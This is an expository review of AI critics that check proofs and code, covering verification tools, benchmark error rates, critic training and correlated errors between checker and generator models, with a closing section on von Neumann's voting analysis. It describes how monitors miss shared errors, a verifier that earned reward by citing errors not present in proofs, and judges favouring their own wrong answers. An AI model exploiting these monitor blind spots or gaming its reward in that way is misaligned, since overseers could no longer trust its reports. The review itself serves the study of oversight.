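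These results come from OSVerify's own developers and are less certain than their decimal places imply. The researchers chose the best threshold for each method on the same proofs they used to score it. With 35 correct proofs, a 5 per cent limit on false alarms allows only one. A checker that wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct proofs in the long run would meet that limit about one time in eight, even if its threshold had been fixed in advance.

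A checker could also do well on Putnam100 by telling two writing styles apart, because the correct proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones were written by AI models. Training the validator, partly on other Putnam problems, helped most on this set. It did not help on Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the correct and the wrong proofs. Nie and colleagues instead attribute the lack of improvement on Hard2Verify to the validator having already confirmed nearly everything the proposer found. The gain on FirstProof-Eval, from 58 to 62 per cent, is probably a better guide to what the training achieved.

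### Checking every step

OSVerify accepts a proof unless it confirms an error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an agent that instead accepts a proof only after verifying every step.

All steps start as "open". The agent picks one and tries to write it out in more detail, recording what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from the literature, and what is routine background. Any theorem from outside the proof needs a precise citation or its own proof. If the detailed version is sound, the agent marks the step as verified. To mark it as flawed, the agent has to identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then checks its objection and reopens the step if the objection is a quibble. It rejects the whole proof when it confirms a flaw, or when it has resumed work five times in a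 row without progress.

Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs, of which experts had judged 10 invalid and 11 valid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. The step-by-step agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those three concerned a kind of group that specialists always assume to be "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it. The agent lacked this background knowledge and did not make the assumption.

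In a test by its own author, the method caught only two more flawed proofs. This shows that forcing a model to write out the details can expose an error that a general reading misses, but it doesn't show how often. The method also wrongly rejected three valid proofs out of 11, which would be far too many for a project that hopes to keep rare discoveries. The agent can also reject a proof just because the agent got stuck, in which case the writer of the proof learns which step was the problem but not what is wrong with it.

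### What general-purpose models miss

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Experts with doctoral-level training examined 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. They read each proof to the end, even after finding a slip, because a proof with a harmless slip in notation can still fail later. Eleven models then judged the same proofs. The table gives percentages for five of them. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts'.

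| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 27 | 21 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 22 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51 | 6 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 4 | 35 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 61 | 5 | 31 |

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small model, accepted 251 invalid proofs but rejected only 17 valid ones. No model in the test was good at both rejecting invalid proofs and accepting valid ones, partly because the researchers had removed the easy cases. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each proof several times, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Error rates would therefore be lower on ordinary proofs, and the selection puts Intern-S2-Preview-35B at a particular disadvantage. Developers have also released stronger models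 since the test.

The last column matters for repairing proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 per cent of the wrong proofs but gave an adequate reason for only 55 per cent of all the wrong proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete critique. A generator that followed such a critique might change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

GPT-5.5 was too strict in 94 of its 95 false alarms, treating a customary omission, an equivalent wording or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. An AI judge made a related mistake in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compared AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with those in Thomas Heath's edition. Two of the propositions concern only square numbers, but Heath also proves the case of cubes, and the judge marked AI proofs as incomplete for leaving cubes out.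 Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed every error the judge reported. They confirmed 26 and overturned three, and all three overturned errors came from those two propositions.

A critic may describe a proof accurately and still be wrong about what the proof needs. OSVerify's "minor" label is meant for such cases, but whether an omission is minor depends on the reader, since a specialist may accept a gap that a student could not fill.

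Most errors that models miss are gaps in an argument rather than mistakes in calculation. Faulty reasoning and incomplete structure account for 99 of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. GPT-5.5 seldom makes structural errors in its own proofs, so a model can still miss a kind of mistake in someone else's work that it avoids in its own. Still, on 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both writing and checking proofs, the models that wrote better proofs also rejected more wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 11 models. They also tended to reject more correct proofs, though that correlation was weaker.

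### Critics on research manuscripts

*On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) made heavy use of AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a statement in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Chi ran 12 separate checks of a draft with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. That run found a false claim about the coefficients of a power series and suggested a fix for the three places affected. A further OSVerify run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

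An older model thus caught what two newer models had missed in 12 passes, which suggests that the procedure made the difference. But 12 passes by only two models are worth much less than 12 independent opinions. We can't tell from this how often the same thing would happen with other manuscripts. Liu is also one of OSVerify's developers.

Liu's notes describe a similar case, a manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture in representation theory. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing. OSVerify then caught another error that broke the repaired proof. Fixing one error is little evidence that the rest of a proof is correct, so the whole argument needs to be checked again after a repair.

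Some researchers get a similar effect by setting one company's model against another's. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and Codex try to refute them. The problem was to design payments that would discourage students and teachers from gaming a grading system. The pair caught three of its own false claims, including one that the payments would balance, which Koren thinks a single confident pass would have left in. In another run, Claude worked alone under strict rules for writing proofs and produced the most polished but least checked document. Koren presents this as a single example by one operator and has not verified the resulting mathematics, so there may be more errors than the three the pair caught.

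Critics also work inside systems that search for proofs. Nie and colleagues added OSVerify to an agent that writes a proof, submits it for checking and tries again. The combined system proved three open statements in the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures linking number theory to other parts of mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs. Liu argues that such systems need a strict checker, because otherwise false lemmas pile up in the shared store of results and later work builds on them.

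All these cases are biased toward success, because people tend to report the errors a critic finds, and an error it overlooks goes unnoticed until somebody else finds it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, covering 372 groups of results. According to Liu, they came from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half the manuscripts had not been verified when they were published. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. Some had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI said that some of the others "could have issues".

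OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. Liu adds that OpenAI had also revised fourteen others within days.

Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions come to 2.4 per cent of the release. The share with errors is at least that high, since this counts only errors that somebody found and acted on in the first few days. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, this time with a leading model, on 11 OpenAI preprints, which Liu traces to the same release. Each preprint claimed to solve a central problem in its field. OSVerify found mathematical mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed and OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

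The figures of 11 out of 11 and 2.4 per cent are not directly comparable because they count different things. Long papers by human mathematicians often contain mistakes that can be fixed by changing a few lines, and OSVerify has found some in papers already published in leading journals. The 11 preprints were also among the most ambitious, so they may not be typical. The false alarm rate cannbe calculated from the number of confirmed mistakes alone, without the number of objections that the experts dismissed.

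The episode does show how the work of checking can move from producers to readers. Three weeks earlier, in an essay that Nie and colleagues cite, the mathematician Henry Cohn had warned that releasing AI-generated solutions without verification would shift a great deal of work onto the research community. A good critic reduces that work, but experts still had to decide which of OSVerify's objections were right.

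### How developers train critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes some of the first language-model critics, which OpenAI trained to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticised code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers then trained the model to write the kind of critique that people preferred when comparing several. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. The researchers could make it list more problems or fewer, and longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones. People working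 with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

A critic trained only to give correct verdicts can be rewarded even when its reasons are wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, includes a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score. DeepSeek first rewarded the verifier for matching the scores of human experts, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while citing errors that were not in it. DeepSeek then trained another model to check whether the cited problems were real and justified the score, and made that model's rating part of the reward. The average quality rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were no less accurate. The same checking model produced those quality ratings, so part of the rise may reflect a verifier that had learned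 to write critiques that this model rates highly.

Kong and colleagues tried the same idea, judging the results against expert labels. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, added one measure at a time, and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training. The table gives percentages.

| | Wrong proofs rejected | Right proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6 | 76.1 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67.3 | 65.5 |
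| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| More expert-labelled hard proofs | 79.8 | 56.8 |
| Repaired proofs added as right examples | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Acceptance only if eight passes all accept | 85.0 | 79.4 |

Rewarding the reasons seems to have helped, but the gain over rewarding verdicts was at most a few proofs out of 94. The balance of the training data mattered more. Most of the hard proofs that experts had labelled were wrong, and the model learned to reject too many proofs. To fix this, the researchers had models repair about 1,200 faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the results to the training data as examples of correct proofs. The share of correct proofs that the model accepted rose by almost 25 percentage points. Other AI models had judged the repairs correct, so some of those examples may be wrong.

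The final row also shows that a model's verdicts on correct proofs change little when it repeats the check. The model accepted 81 per cent of correct proofs on one pass and 79 per cent on all eight passes. If the passes had been independent, it would have accepted only 19 per cent all eight times.

The finished checker did better than GPT-5.5, which rejected 80.0 per cent of the wrong proofs in this sample but accepted only 63.2 per cent of the right ones. A small model with suitable training can therefore compete with a much stronger general-purpose model, at least on proofs like those it trained on.

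OSVerify's validator needs labels for individual errors, which experts rarely supply, so Nie and colleagues produced them automatically. If a proof was correct, they labelled every proposed error as not substantial. If it was wrong, they gave the untrained validator a correct solution for comparison and asked for five judgements of each proposed error. They labelled the error as substantial if at least three judgements said it was, and otherwise discarded it. The correct solution makes judging easier during training, but the validator must then judge errors without one.

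### Code review in daily use

AI companies now run critics on much of the code their engineers and models write. Code critics have an advantage over proof critics because they can often run the program to check whether a suspected bug is real.

In December 2025, OpenAI described the reviewer it had built into Codex, which can read the whole code base and run code. OpenAI set it to raise fewer objections, accepting more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, so that engineers would trust the objections it did raise. CriticGPT's researchers had faced the same tradeoff. Inside OpenAI, engineers changed their code in response to about half of the reviewer's comments.

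In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a review tool that broadly resembles OSVerify. Several agents search a proposed change for bugs in parallel, and the system tries to verify each suspected bug before reporting it. Anthropic said that the share of its own code changes receiving substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 per cent, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect.

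Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither set of figures is strictly an error rate. An engineer may ignore a mistaken comment without marking it wrong, or skip a correct one because the bug is not worth fixing. The miss rate is even harder to measure from daily use, since nobody knows how many bugs remain in the code that passed. To estimate it, a company would have to plant bugs, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT, or trace later failures to changes the reviewer had let through.

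## When the checker makes the same mistake as the system it checks

Planted bugs can make a code reviewer look better than it is. A contractor plants a bug deliberately, but a model that writes one by accident has failed to notice it, and a reviewer that runs on the same model or a similar one may fail to notice it too. The reviewer could then miss a much larger share of the model's own bugs than of planted ones.

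### How often two systems accept the same false claim

Suppose two systems judge the same list of false claims without seeing each other's verdicts. The first accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. When both accept the same false claim, neither objects. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The definition of correlation gives its frequency in terms of p₁, p₂ and the error correlation ρ, which is zero if the systems err independently and positive if they err on the same claims more often than independent systems would.

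1. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first system accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second system. The average of E₁ is p₁, and the average of E₂ is p₂.
2. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both systems accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement.
3. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is the rate of false agreement minus p₁p₂.
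4. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of something that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 is √(p(1 − p)).

Rearranging gives

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For example, suppose the first system accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the second accepts 5 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 false claims, of which the first system accepts 100 and the second 50.

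| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the first system's errors that the second misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 25 (2.5%) | 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 50 (5%) | 50% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the two systems err at different rates. It is highest when all 50 of the second system's errors are among the first system's 100.

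In every row, the second system accepts 5 per cent of all false claims. But when it checks the first system, only the 100 false claims that the first system accepted matter, and it can miss anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of those. It could miss less than 5 per cent if the two systems' errors were negatively correlated, though measurements on language models rarely find that.

Correlation between two systems' errors increases the share of false claims that both accept, and the increase is proportionally larger when the systems are more accurate. If each accepts 20 per cent of false claims, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that both accept from 4 per cent, the figure for independent errors, to 8.8 per cent, about twice as much. If each accepts only 1 per cent, the same correlation raises it from 0.01 to 0.31 per cent, about 30 times as much.

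### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority output. Estimates of how much this would improve reliability assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

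In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared its results with those of a 28th program that they had tested extensively.

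The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. One program failed on 97 inputs, and one program from the other university also failed on 94 of them. If these two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

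About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 degrees, but forgot that this is also true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that ordinary testing tends to remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones. The same might happen with a reasoning model that checks its work before answering. The errors that remain are ones its own checks missed, so a similar checker is likely to miss them too.

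Two programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong outputs, so comparing them would reveal the problem. Knight and Leveson's experiment counted failures on the same input, so it probably overstates how often a vote would have missed an error. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

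Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, since five versions cost roughly five times as much as one. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The classic argument for asking several judges is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability, above one half, and the members err independently. Then the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If each member is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 98.0 per cent. If the members always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent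 of the time however many there are.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose that n judges have the same error rate and that every pair has error correlation ρ. The share of judges who are wrong varies from item to item, and its variance is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where v is the variance for a single judge. For k independent judges the variance would be v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

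effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families (series of related models, usually from one developer). The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs, and the ground truth was the label that most of 100 people had chosen.

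The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. In a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of errors and made some allowance for difficult items, but otherwise made the judges' errors independent, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them.

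Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people also disagreed a lot. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 items. But even on those items the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity is a small part of the explanation. On a different task, choosing the better of two AI replies, the figure was 1.99. Weighting the votes helped little. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and one whose judges made independent errors, even with access to the correct answers.

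A panel with few effective votes can still be very accurate. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each with three different prompts, used product descriptions to judge whether a stated property, such as the colour silver, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, much like Kohli's panel. Yet an expert who audited 100 of their unanimous verdicts overturned none. The description often states the answer, which makes shared mistakes less likely. The error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and the audit covered only verdicts that matched a label from the program that had generated the data.

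The effective number of votes also does not determine how often an entire panel is wrong. For example, three judges might answer the same four questions. In the first case, judges A and B are wrong on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. In the second case, all three are wrong on the first question, and each is wrong alone on one of the others. Every judge is wrong half the time in both cases, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. But all three judges are never wrong together in the first case, while they are on a quarter of the questions in the second.

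Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures its effect. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), all 67 tested models were wrong. A statistical model that used the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. A vote among the models could never be right on those problems, because no model gave the correct answer. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model.

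### How often language models share errors

The broadest measurements of shared errors come from public leaderboards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on rating job applicants. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

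Some agreement above chance is to be expected, though, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and two students who have never met will often choose the same one. The figures therefore don't show how much of the agreement comes from the way developers build language models. They also differ from the error correlation in the formula, which measures whether two systems err on the same questions. Both measures matter when answers can take many forms, because a checker that makes a different mistake from the generator will still disagree with it. On a yes-or-no question, only the error correlation matters, because two wrong answers are always the same.

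More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if the remaining mistakes overlap more, checking them with a second model helps less. Suppose two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.2. Both will accept the same false claim 2.8 per cent of the time. If both error rates fell to 5 per cent while the correlation rose to 0.5, that figure would still be 2.6 per cent.

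Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, answering 51 per cent correctly against the smaller Qwen model's 41. Across all nine judges, models that made similar errors to the judge received higher scores than their accuracy alone would explain. Preventing a model from grading its own work therefore does not remove the problem, since a different model with similar errors may be nearly as lenient.

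Models may recognise and favour their own style. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge answers when the author is hidden. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. A judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

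A model can still recognise familiar wording when the author is hidden, but another of the experiments suggests a simpler cause, which is that the model misreads the image in the same way each time. When it answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79 per cent of cases. Showing the checker only the question and comparing its answer with the generator's therefore doesn't help much when both are the same model.

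Self-consistency, a popular technique, also relies on repetition. A model answers a question several times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. This works if wrong answers differ from one another while right ones agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning at length changes this, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Comparing each model with itself rules out differences in size or training data.

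For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would be the same. This chance was higher with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five sets of problems. On competition mathematics, it rose from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model and from 30 to 49 per cent for the larger. The pattern also held among problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. This suggests that the rise isn't only because the problems a model still gets wrong after reasoning are the ones with a tempting wrong answer.

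When a reasoning model is wrong, asking it again is less likely to expose the mistake, but it is also wrong less often. With reasoning on, the share of problems that the model got right in fewer than half of its attempts was 2.7 times smaller. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the accuracy of a vote. The concentration of errors is still a problem for anyone who treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign that an answer is right, because the model repeats its remaining errors more consistently.

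### What a model from another family adds

A natural remedy is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, on five sets of true and false claims. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They mostly compared the probes' errors rather than the models' written answers.

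With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, false agreement is 4 per cent plus 16 per cent of ρ. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. But if the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 26 per cent of false claims, false agreement returns to 9.8 per cent. Something like this happened in the study. Two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out made the comparison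 fairer, but the benefit was still about one percentage point with one kind of probe and zero with the other.

Individual pairs differed far more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5 to 29 per cent. A developer would learn much more from testing several candidate checkers on the generator's actual errors than from knowing who made them. Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound on shared error that can be calculated without ground truth.

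Diversity can matter more when models accept fewer false claims. These models accepted many, so about half of their false agreement would have occurred even if their errors had been independent. If two models each accepted only 1 per cent of false claims, nearly all of their false agreement would come from correlation, and the same reduction in ρ would cut it by more than a quarter. The models were also tested on fixed claims with lengthy reasoning switched off, so the results do not measure how often one model would accept another's own arguments.

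Other comparisons show a modest benefit from diversity. In the product study, three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8 per cent of the time, against 89.9 per cent for one family with three prompts. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than a group with more similar errors when their members were equally good. In Kohli's panel, however, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, well above the 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Taking only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

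Models with different names may also be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Systems that differ more in design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. When a decision model called Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0 per cent of the time. The rate would have been 50.3 per cent if their errors were independent.

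The task may be part of the explanation. On most of the criteria with graded scores, such as essay quality, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters. The raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case Jev and the models all lacked the same information. Replacing one judge with another can't fix that, but telling them the conventions might.

### What a different method adds

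Another option is to change how the checker works. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps. Each step must state what changed and justify the change with a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges examine the steps. For example, if an argument assumes without saying so that a number is not zero, the assumption should show up as a change without a justification.

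The researchers planted one error in each of 95 proofs and compared Theoria with a holistic judge, which reads the whole proof at once. Both used GPT-5.5 with web search. Theoria caught 90 of the errors and the holistic judge caught 79. The difference was greatest for hidden assumptions, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the holistic judge caught 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors.

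Of the 95 errors, Theoria caught 12 that the holistic judge missed, the holistic judge caught one that Theoria missed, and both missed four. If they had missed errors independently at the same rates, they would have shared about one miss. The four shared misses correspond to an error correlation of about 0.4, roughly the same as in Kohli's panel. Theoria helped by lowering the miss rate. Adding the holistic judge to it would have caught only one more error, although Saldivar and Slivinski present the methods as complementary.

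The errors that arose naturally on 185 difficult exam questions are better evidence for complementary methods. Theoria and two holistic judges, one using Claude Opus and the other OpenAI's Codex, each accepted 105 answers. Theoria wrongly accepted nine, the Opus judge eight and the Codex judge seven. Theoria and the Opus judge shared only two of these errors. The system that produced the answers had got 30 wrong, so independent misses would have overlapped on about 9 × 8/30, or 2.4. But Theoria and the Codex judge shared four, and so did the two holistic judges. These errors involved only 15 questions in all, so the overlaps could easily have come out differently.

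Requiring two methods to agree reduced errors. Of the 86 answers that both Theoria and the Codex judge accepted, 82 were right, an error rate of just under 5 per cent. On their own, their error rates were about 9 and 7 per cent. Requiring agreement also let fewer right answers through, 82 instead of 96 or 98.

A better procedure may also make it safer for one model to check itself. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and verifies mathematical proofs. In early versions, the same model did both jobs in separate sessions, and it too often accepted proofs with subtle flaws. The researchers then divided the verification into narrower tasks, such as comparing the theorem word for word with the original problem, looking up every citation, and checking the logic step by step. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, the new version accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs,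 and experts judged all 17 correct. Even if 16 per cent of the proofs the system accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about one time in 20. The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

Jin and colleagues tried something similar with medical images. If the model's second attempt at a question gave a different answer from its first, their procedure identified a visible feature that would decide between the two, such as which side of the body an abnormality was on. A fresh run of the same model then reported that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the report into a verdict. The procedure caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers that the ordinary check had accepted, but also rejected 12 per cent of the right ones. It cannot catch an error that the model repeats on its second attempt, because there are then no differing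 answers to decide between.

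## How reliable the members of a checking network must be

In Jin and colleagues' procedure, a fixed rule turned the model's report into a verdict, and that step never failed. In other systems, a language model combines the verdicts and can make mistakes in doing so. Computer engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s, when machines ran on thousands of vacuum tubes and any tube could fail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how reliable the parts must be if their outputs are put to a vote, and three engineers at the University of Illinois later worked out how many parts must be sound if they test one another.

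### Three machines and an unreliable vote

*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956. It describes machines made of simple parts that answer yes or no, each of which gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability. Without correction, these errors accumulate. For example, if a memory cell repeatedly copies its own content and each copy goes wrong with probability 0.01, the content is right only 57 per cent of the time after 100 copies, which is little better than chance.

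The remedy is to build three copies of the machine and take the majority answer. But the component that determines the majority is also unreliable, so the calculation has two steps.

1. Suppose each machine is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. At least two of the three are wrong with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which equals 3x² − 2x³. Call this w.
2. The voter reports the opposite of the majority with probability e. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. That happens with probability (1 − e)w + e(1 − w), which equals e + (1 − 2e)w.

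The new error rate is therefore

e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

If x is only an upper limit on each machine's error rate, the formula gives an upper limit on the output's error rate. To reduce errors further, an engineer can treat the whole arrangement as one machine, build three of those, and put their outputs to another vote. The table shows two cases of repeated voting.

| Votes | Voter fails 5% of the time | Voter fails 20% of the time |
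|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.423 |

With the better voter, the error rate settles near 0.059. It can't fall below 0.05, the voter's own error rate, because a voter delivers the final output. With the worse voter, voting raises the error rate towards one half, even though the original machines are twice as good as in the other case.

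The dividing line is e = 1/6. To see why, write x as 1/2 − d, where d is the machine's margin over a coin toss. Putting this into the formula gives a new margin of

(1 − 2e)(3d/2 − 2d³).

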